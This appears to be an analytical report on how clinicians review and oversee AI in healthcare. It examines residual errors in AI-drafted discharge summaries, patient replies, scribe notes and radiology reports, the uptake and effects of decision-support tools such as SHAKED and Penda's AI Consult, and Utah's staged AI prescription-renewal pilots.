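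In the trial, 20 of the 44 errors reached the signed documents, about one for every three children. Sixteen of those 20 were wrongly expanded abbreviations. Doctors probably noticed invented tests and symptoms more easily because they had just treated the child and knew what had not happened. A wrong expansion is harder to spot because it replaces something real with a phrase that fits the sentence. Automation bias may contribute, but it would not explain why the same people removed most of the invented additions.

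Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential in either group. With no such cases in 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, since a rate of one in 20 would produce no cases in 58 records about 5% of the time. A busy emergency department would want to rule out a much lower rate.

Families understood the documents about equally well, with a difference of −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10) in what the trial called record-concordant understanding. This outcome measures whether a family's understanding matches the record, so a family who believed a wrong expansion in the record would count as having understood. It may therefore be a poor test of the effect of residual errors.

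The trial took place at one centre, did not follow the children's longer-term health, and analysed only 76% of those randomised. Doctors also make errors when they fill in templates, and the detection rates come only from the AI group, so these rates do not show whether the AI group's signed documents contained more mistakes than the conventional ones.

### Edits as a measure of quality

Some studies treat a low edit rate as a sign of a good draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 general medicine admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text that other physicians had written. The study concludes that the AI's summaries were of higher quality. The AI's summaries were closer to what the revising physicians wanted, but any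 misreading the physicians failed to notice would also have kept the AI's edit rate low.

Approval by a reviewer has the same weakness. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays, half with AI-generated summaries and half with the original clinicians' summaries. Twelve doctors who did not know the source of each summary approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the human ones. Hiding the source removed any prejudice for or against AI, but the doctors would have missed some errors in both kinds of summary. The comparison is fair if those errors are equally easy to notice, but it overstates the quality of the AI summaries if their fluent prose hides mistakes better.

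Counting edits can also overstate the number of errors. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which uses clinicians' edits to improve drafting models, separates factual conflicts from rewording and from cuts to repeated material. According to its instructions, many details found only in the AI's version are clinically valid, so a detail is not necessarily wrong because a clinician left it out.

Editing sometimes removes useful content. In the Korean study, six emergency physicians wrote notes on 50 past cases in a simulated health record, with and without AI drafts. Evaluators scored the notes from 1 to 5. JUCM reports average completeness scores of 4.03 for the physicians' own notes, 4.23 for the edited AI drafts and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The physicians may have cut details they thought unnecessary.

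### Replies to patients

When patients message their doctors through an online portal, some health systems now offer the doctor an AI-drafted reply to edit, send or discard. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well doctors check these drafts. Twenty primary care physicians answered 18 messages in a simulated inbox. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. The physicians submitted between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

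When a physician sends a faulty draft unedited, the hospital can at least count it among the replies sent unchanged. The other missed errors were in replies that the physicians had edited, so a hospital that measured review by edit rate would have counted those replies as reviewed.

A draft can also influence what a doctor thinks to mention. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), cancer doctors answered simulated questions from patients, and their edited replies were more similar to the AI's drafts than to the replies they wrote unaided. The doctors judged that, if sent unedited, 7.1% of the drafts could have caused severe harm and one could have caused death.

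Studies of live use have focused on time and workload. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that clinicians at Stanford used the drafts for an average of 20% of their replies. They saved no time but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians at UC San Diego spent 21.8% longer reading messages when they had drafts and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, but the time they took to reply did not change. They may have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts carefully, or they may just have had more text to read.

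Stanford clinicians used a fifth of the drafts, which is mildly reassuring because it means they were not accepting everything. The rate of use does not measure how many errors they missed in the drafts they used.

### Notes from recorded conversations

An ambient AI scribe drafts the note from the audio of a consultation. Because the clinician was in the room, fabricated details should be easier to spot than in a summary of other people's work. That advantage shrinks if the clinician doesn't review the notes until the end of a day with 20 patients.

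*Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital administration, cites a pilot that examined 356 notes drafted by an ambient system. Of these notes, 18% had omissions and 11.5% had invented content. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would receive about one such draft daily. Clinicians edited a median of 9% of the text, though this varied widely. In a 400-word note, 9% is 36 words, which could include a corrected dose or only changes in style, so the amount of editing doesn't show whether clinicians corrected the dangerous errors.

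Randomised evidence from routine care shows modest benefits. Lukac and colleagues compared two commercial AI scribes with usual documentation. One cut the time physicians spent on notes by about 9.5% relative to usual practice, while the other made no clear difference. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that some measures of burnout improved with both scribes, and that both still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

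### Drafted radiology reports

A radiologist who checks a drafted report has the complete source, the image, on screen. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied live use of AI-drafted X-ray reports in a US health system. They compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote using the drafts with 11,980 written without them. The average time per report was 189 seconds without drafts and 160 seconds with them, a 15.5% reduction. Other radiologists reviewed a sample of 800 reports and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality.

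This study gives better evidence than most that AI drafts save time safely, because it measured accuracy as well as speed. However, it did not randomise the radiologists, and its sample of 800 could miss a small increase in rare errors. The workflow can also become AI-first if a radiologist reads "no fracture" before looking at the image.

### Record summaries at Mount Sinai

Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, evaluated a tool from Epic that summarises the records of hospital patients. The results, posted in August 2026, cover the tool's output before any clinician has corrected it. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters and drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

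A summary that draws on 6% of the hospital notes may still be good, because the notes repeat one another. But a clinician who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the other 94% were repetitive or contained something important.

The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into factual statements and checked each one. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary. Yesil Science describes nearly one in eight facts as fabricated, which assumes that every flag was correct. The detector's results matched physicians' judgments on 96.95% of the statements in a validation set, so the true rate could be as low as about 9% if all its mistakes were incorrect flags, or as high as about 15% if they were all missed errors. The validation set contained only five summaries, which adds further uncertainty.

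The tool was also inconsistent. When it summarized the same patient twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A clinician who had checked one summary would therefore have to check the other from scratch.

In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of scepticism. It could equally be a cause for concern, because the summaries contained about seven doubtful statements each.

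### Time saved and time spent checking

Whether a draft saves time depends on how thoroughly the clinician checks it:

net time saved = time to write unaided − (time to read + time to check + time to edit)

Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to write a summary, or two minutes to read an AI draft and two to edit it. If the doctor doesn't check the draft against the record, using it saves six minutes. If the draft contains 60 statements, as at Mount Sinai, and each takes five seconds to verify, the saving falls to one minute. At ten seconds per statement, using the draft takes four minutes longer than writing the summary from scratch. Searching the record for omissions would add more time.

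Few doctors would check all 60 facts, because they already know some of them and can concentrate on medicines, allergies, diagnoses and follow-up. But a study that measures time and not missed errors can't separate the time saved by the draft from the time saved by skipping checks, and the most careless reviewers will appear to gain the most.

The measured savings vary widely.

| Study | Setting | Change in time |
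|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Live use, X-ray reports | 29 seconds less per report |
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised trial in routine care, two scribes | 9.5% less with one, no clear change with the other |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Live use, patient messages | 21.8% more reading time, no change in reply time |
| Rehabilitation summaries cited in *Beyond accuracy and time saved* | Hospital study | Median down from 23 to 10 minutes |

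The rehabilitation result shows why saving time is not enough. Of the 11 summaries that researchers sampled for a safety check, nine contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify. Therapists have plenty of time for verification if they use the 13 minutes saved for it.

A smaller trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised ophthalmology doctors to edit AI drafts or to write from templates, using six simulated patient records. Among the 17 who finished, discharge summaries took 59 seconds less with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Referral letters took longer with AI. They are often short, so correcting a draft can easily take more time than writing the letter.

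AI drafts may relieve clinicians more than they save them time. *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue* (Yesil, 2026) reports that pre-drafted documents saved barely three minutes per note but meaningfully reduced burnout, and clinicians at Stanford felt better without saving any time. Correcting a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch, but some of the relief could also come from clinicians checking less than they should, which a burnout questionnaire would not detect.

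### Links, flags and fixed rules

One common safeguard links each statement in a draft to the passage it came from. With a working link, a reviewer can check a statement in seconds instead of searching the record, and an invented statement should have no passage to link to. Misreadings are harder to catch. If a draft misreads "RA" as "right arm", the link would still lead to the correct line, and the reviewer would notice the mistake only by opening the link and thinking about the abbreviation. Links don't help reviewers find omissions, because a missing fact has no statement in the draft to link from.

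Software can instead search the source for facts that the draft left out. *CARE* (2026) tested a tool that flags possible omissions and inventions. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 deidentified documents with AI summaries, some with flags and some without, in random order. Coverage of true omissions rose from 50.4% without flags to 79.0% with them, but an omission counted as covered if the tool flagged it, whether or not the clinician reacted. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

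In a simulation with three reviewers, clinicians using a tool that flags invented content still left in 44% of the sentences that contained it, and removed or rewrote the rest. This suggests that a flag helps only if the clinician acts on it, as with the alerts that radiologists dismissed in breast screening.

A hospital may do better to prevent errors in expanding abbreviations than to rely on a reviewer to catch them. It could stop the model from expanding abbreviations, or replace the model's expansions with a fixed list of approved meanings, much as the Korean system does with fixed rules for the names of medicines. A list can't resolve an abbreviation with two local meanings, but the system can leave it unexpanded and mark it for the clinician. A mistake in a fixed rule also recurs in the same form every time, so staff need to find and correct it only once.

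### Comparing drafts with signed versions

Yesil recommends that hospitals compare unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that persist. To do this, a hospital needs to keep the raw drafts, which are lost if the system overwrites them during editing. It also needs the source, because comparing only the draft and the signed version shows what the clinician changed, and the errors the clinician missed are in the unchanged text.

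| Content in the draft | Content in the signed version | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Successful correction |
| Wrong | Unchanged | Residual error |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Failed correction |
| Right | Unchanged | Correct acceptance |
| Right | Wrong, or missing although needed | Error introduced by the reviewer |

An auditor who has all three texts can fill in this table for each type of error, but has to count facts missing from the draft separately, starting from the source. This gives detection rates like those in the paediatric trial, along with the number of errors that reviewers introduced.

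A useful estimate of how often clinicians correct errors takes many drafts. At the trial's rate of 22 wrong expansions in 58 drafts, an auditor would need to read about 260 drafts to find 100 of them. If clinicians had corrected 27 of those 100, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. Studying rarer errors, such as a wrong dose, would require far more drafts or a simulation with planted errors, like the one Biro and colleagues ran. An automated detector could reduce the reading, but physicians would have to check its flags and a sample of the statements it did not flag.

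Asking clinicians to report bad drafts is cheaper than auditing them but less dependable. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that helps clinicians find information and write notes. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it over five months, but the amount of feedback fell. Clinicians also can't report errors they haven't noticed, and those are the errors an audit is most needed to find.

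### The five questions for signed drafts

| Question | Discharge documents | Scribe notes | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the person act? | After the AI has written the draft and before release | After the visit, sometimes hours later | Before release, ideally after reading the image without the draft |
| Which cases does the person see? | Every draft | Every draft | Every draft |
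| Does the person see the underlying evidence? | Only if the clinician opens the record or remembers the events | The clinician was present, and may have a transcript or recording | Yes, the image is on screen |
| What happens if the person does nothing? | The draft stays unsigned, but once the clinician signs, any sentence left alone goes out as written | The same | The same |
| Who can stop the system? | The clinician can discard one draft, while the hospital controls the software | The clinician can write the note unaided, while the health system controls the software | The radiologist can dictate a new report, while the health system controls the software |

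## Advice that clinicians can request or ignore

Clinicians can leave AI advice about a diagnosis or treatment unread and continue the patient's care without it, whereas an AI draft needs a signature, so somebody has to deal with it.

Clinicians may have to open a tool and ask for its advice, or the software may check the record as they type and warn them when it detects a possible mistake, much as PRAIM's safety net prompts radiologists. The clinician makes the decision either way, but people usually ask for advice only when they suspect they need it.

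Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinician Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold, a diagnosis on which few clinicians would have asked for a second opinion. A yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

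In this arrangement the AI checks the clinician, who then has to judge the AI's advice. Its benefit depends on three quantities:

share of errors corrected = share the tool identifies × share of those warnings that clinicians see × share of the warnings seen that they act on

Suppose a tool can identify 80 of every 100 errors. If clinicians open it for a random 30% of cases and act on half the warnings they see, they correct 12 errors. If it shows every warning automatically and they still act on half, they correct 40. But if the interruptions annoy them so much that they act on only 15% of warnings, they again correct only 12.

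### SHAKED: good advice that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED combines several large language models to advise doctors in a hospital emergency department. A four-week study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

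Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% during the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) with each additional hour on shift. A doctor with a 67% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift, or odds of two to one, would have a chance of about 35% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. That may explain some of the decline within a shift, but late in a shift the department can also be fuller, or a doctor may be finishing with existing patients instead of assessing new ones. Fatigue does not explain why use fell over the study, because doctors presumably worked similar hours in the first week and the fourth. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the tool helped with. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests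 that doctors were choosing when to use it.

An early study like this can show whether a tool works in a real department, how staff use it and whether it has obvious safety problems. It is much weaker evidence of benefit, because nobody randomised the patients and differences between the units could have hidden an effect or created a false one. Low use also dilutes any effect. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes whenever a doctor opened it, 30% use would shorten the unit's average stay by only six minutes, or 2%.

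One of the 100 sampled outputs was inappropriate, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The study found no adverse events, but it was too small to rule out rare ones.

### AI Consult on request

Penda's tool, AI Consult, also began as something clinicians had to open. From February 2024, they could click a button, choose the kind of feedback they wanted and receive advice from an OpenAI model. Most of its users are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and see patients without a doctor present.

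Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians' use of AI Consult rose from 4% of visits at first to 47% eight months later. Over the whole period, they used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits. Training and support from colleagues helped, as did a shorter form of advice, which became the most popular option. In the one-month hospital pilot that Yuksel describes, 18 of 28 senior physicians used a language model daily, while five stopped after first trying it. Four weeks may have been too short to tell at what level use of SHAKED would settle.

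Penda's clinicians sometimes didn't ask for advice because a case looked familiar, typing in enough detail took time, or the network failed. Another reason was that the advice could recommend medicines unavailable in Kenya or misidentify a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Obong'o and colleagues warn that confident clinicians may not ask for help even when they need it. Emergency physicians interviewed for *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* were similarly reluctant to count themselves among those who would benefit.

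Clinicians who open the advice may not use it carefully. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through written cases. When the clinicians chatted with a language model, they tended to scan its answer for one confirming detail and move on.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence from real consultations. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which Penda's clinicians had requested detailed advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The advice contained a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and clinicians wholly or partly followed it in 67 of those (58%). Helpful advice reduced an existing risk in only 118 of the 547 visits where the clinician's first note raised a safety concern (22%).

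Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. A later audit of the most serious cases makes this comparison less alarming. It found that many were matters of judgement, and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas helpful advice usually requires a change of plan. The follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

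### Warnings that appear automatically

Penda replaced the button in January 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians had often ignored correct advice and that many visits had gone unchecked. The new version sends the record to the model whenever a clinician finishes a main field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and shows the result in one of three colours.

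| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Only red warnings are impossible to miss. Clinicians choose whether to open a yellow warning, although the bell alerts them that there is one to read.

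Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the rules for red warnings about incomplete histories because clinicians were getting too many pop-ups, which is also a problem with sepsis alerts. Missing vital signs still trigger a red warning.

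Penda then randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the new version, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. These results exclude the first month, which Penda treated as a settling-in period.

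| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11 |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 14 |

The treatment figures imply that the panel found an error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. However, two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

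The raters also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. This matters most for history-taking, where a question the clinician asked but did not write down looks the same as one never asked.

Patients reported little difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a gap that could be due to chance, and only about 39% answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are co-authors. The raters did not know which group they were judging, but OpenAI's involvement is a reason to want independent confirmation.

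### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

At first the automatic version changed little. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. This "left in red" rate started at 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for the comparison group, who could not. Some clinicians with access dismissed the warnings, while others got them too late because the system was slow.

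Penda rewrote the software to return most answers within about three seconds and coached clinicians to complete the record before sending the patient on. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to help the others, discussed cases in which a warning had improved care, and publicly recognised good users. It also showed clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers.

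The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The AI group made 4.3% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, and 12.7% fewer afterwards. Penda made the technical repairs and began the coaching at around the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. By the end, the tenth of clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved were resolving fewer of them again.

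Ranking clinicians by this measure is risky because they can clear a warning either by treating the patient differently or just by adding a sentence that satisfies the software. The measure does partly reflect care, since the panel found treatment errors more often in visits left in red (68%) than in those left in green. But 34% of green visits still had a treatment error, and the colour was unrelated to the error rate for investigations.

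One death shows why a hospital must confirm that warnings appear. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after a visit to a clinician in the AI group. The software had produced several red warnings that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The pop-ups did not yet display reliably, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

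### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

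The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

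Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is adjusted, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. Still, a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit.

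The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but detecting a smaller improvement would take far more patients. Bilal Mateen, one of its investigators, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000. The difference between the groups may also have been smaller because Penda had already offered the on-request version at all 16 clinics, and many of the comparison clinicians had probably learned from it.

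An independent panel again preferred the notes written with AI Consult and rated their diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But the trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure, so better notes may be the tool's most reliable effect.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues used no extra incentives or enforcement, so these results are probably closer to what an ordinary clinic could expect than those of Penda's coaching campaign.

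PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial with money from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda.

### What low use means

If a hospital relies on a tool such as SHAKED to catch its doctors' mistakes, oversight fails when doctors don't open it. If the hospital has also cut back on senior doctors' reviews because the tool is available, 30% use would leave most patients with neither check. But 30% use may be sensible if the tool is only a reference for difficult cases.

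Suppose two departments each treat 1,000 patients, and in each department the tool could catch an error for 100 of them. Doctors in each department open it for 300 patients. In the first department, they open it for difficult cases, which include 70 of the 100 patients with errors. In the second, they open it when they have time, and those cases include only 30. The usage logs record 300 uses in each department, but doctors in the first see more than twice as many useful warnings.

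| Explanation for low use | Pattern to look for | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | Use is low at all hours and rises after the hospital fixes a problem | Response times, reasons for closing the tool, use before and after each fix |
| Fatigue or workload | The same doctor opens it less often late in a shift for similar patients | Hours worked, patients per doctor, difficulty of each case |
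| Sound selectivity | The unopened cases contain few errors that the tool would have caught | The tool's hidden output for unopened cases, checked by independent reviewers |
| Overconfidence | Doctors feel sure of unopened cases that contain many such errors | The same hidden output, with the doctor's confidence recorded beforehand |

The hidden output is the most useful of these, and a hospital can collect it by running the tool silently whenever nobody opens it. Penda did this for its comparison group in the 2025 study. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died after a visit in which the software generated several red warnings that the clinician could not see. Hidden output has to reach a reviewer quickly to help the patient as well as the researchers.

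These explanations can overlap. SHAKED's doctors may have been tired and therefore saved the tool for the cases where it helped most. A hospital could test whether low use harms patients by showing the advice automatically on randomly chosen shifts, leaving it on request for the others, and comparing the errors. Neither SHAKED nor Penda has published such a comparison. Penda's switch to automatic warnings came with new instructions for the model and, later, the coaching, so comparing the earlier and later results does not isolate the effect of removing the button.

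### The five questions for advice

| Question | SHAKED | AI Consult with automatic warnings |
|---|---|---|
| When does the person act? | After opening the tool, at a time the doctor chooses | During the visit, after completing a field in the record |
| Which cases does the person see? | Every patient, but the advice only for cases in which the doctor opens it | Every patient, with red warnings on screen and yellow ones behind a bell |
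| Does the person see the underlying evidence? | Yes, the patient and the record | Yes, and often more than the AI, which has only what the clinician typed |
| What happens if the person does nothing? | The advice stays unread and care continues | A yellow warning stays unread, while a red one blocks the next step until the clinician acknowledges it, after which the original plan can stand |
| Who can stop the system? | The doctor can leave it closed, while the hospital controls access | The clinician can reject any advice, while Penda controls the thresholds and can switch the warnings off |

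## AI that acts first and is reviewed afterwards

If no one reviews a prescription renewed by software, the patient gets whatever the software decided, whereas a clinician who ignores advice from a tool such as AI Consult still provides the care they had planned. Software already decides the result for mammograms and X-rays that no clinician reads. Other systems go further and question patients, issue a diagnostic result or send an order to a pharmacy.

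### From eligibility to correction

1. The organisation limits which patients, conditions and actions the system may handle.
2. The AI collects the information it needs and acts, without waiting for approval.
3. If a case meets set criteria, such as a worrying symptom or conflicting information, the AI passes it to a person instead.
4. Staff later review all the AI's actions, or a sample of them.
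5. If they find a mistake, someone contacts the patient, cancels the order or arranges other care.

Human-on-the-loop use depends on all five steps. Automated use relies mainly on the first three, with occasional audits. Poursoltan and colleagues write that evaluation should then concentrate on whether the system escalates the right cases and whether reviewers find errors while they can still correct them. Let *s* be the share of problem cases that the system escalates, *r* the share of the remaining problem cases that later review finds, and *t* the share of those that staff find in time. If staff handle every escalated case properly, then:

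share of problem cases put right = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* × *t*

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 repeat prescription requests, 20 need a change or a medical check. The AI escalates 16 of these and approves the other four. A physician who reviews one of those four has a 75% chance of noticing the problem.

| Review of the AI's approvals | Put right by escalation | Put right by review | Not put right in time |
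|---|---|---|---|
| Every approval, before it takes effect | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Every approval, the next day, with 80% of errors still correctable | 16 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| A monthly 10% sample, with 30% of errors still correctable | 16 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

With the monthly sample, escalation provides almost all the protection. Doubling the sample would help about one more patient in every 11,000 requests, whereas raising *s* from 80% to 90% would help two more in every 1,000. Sampling can still protect later patients by exposing a fault that the organisation then fixes.

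### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use AI for 12 months to renew prescriptions. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

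A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks what the medicine is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If its guidelines support a renewal, it can send the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

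The original list had 192 entries. Doctronic left out controlled substances and injectable drugs. Many entries are vitamins, allergy tablets and creams, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and several heart failure drugs. Doctors renew these routinely, yet a wrong renewal could do serious harm. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

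A case can reach a physician in three ways. The software escalates cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication of the medicine. The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can also send it back. A pharmacist may notice a dangerous combination of drugs, but is less likely to know that the patient has skipped a blood test.

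### Removing prior review in stages

Utah now has several prescribing pilots, and each removes prior review in stages. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. Nolla Health issues first prescriptions, but only of acne creams and gels for adults without severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla's pilot began in September 2026 and will run until October 2027.

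| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients in the original agreement | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Long-term review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

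Legion's AI must agree with physicians in more than 98% of cases during prior review and more than 99% during the next stage, according to a briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's agreement lists a similar benchmark but gives no figure.

The state has tightened Doctronic's first stage. Physicians must now approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the state must agree to the advance. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have allowed blood thinners to advance too. If the groups match the nine drug classes on the original list, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced.

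Even so, 250 cases are too few to rule out rare errors. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none in 1,000, it could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 300 serious errors a year in a service that issued 100,000 renewals annually.

If reviews are monthly, a renewal is reviewed about 15 days after it is issued, on average. By then, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken half of it. A reviewer could still stop a patient from staying on an unsuitable dose for years, but would often be too late to prevent a harmful interaction that develops within days.

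Sources also disagree about how much later review Doctronic will do. The agreement requires physicians to check every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases at this stage. In the illustrative example, a 10% sample would leave nine in ten of the AI's mistaken approvals unchecked by a physician.

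### Doctronic's early results

Doctronic's results for the first five months describe human-in-the-loop use, because a physician approved every renewal during that stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations too cautious.

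| Per 100 requests | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 wanted more information |
| AI escalated the case | 19 | 9 thought it too cautious |

These figures give a rough estimate of *s*. Physicians thought that about 25 or 26 of every 100 requests needed more than a simple renewal, and the AI escalated 19 of them, or about three-quarters. The published headline result is more favorable because a second physician reviewed the case whenever the first asked for more information. At least one physician approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended, and by that standard the AI escalated about 90% of the cases that needed it.

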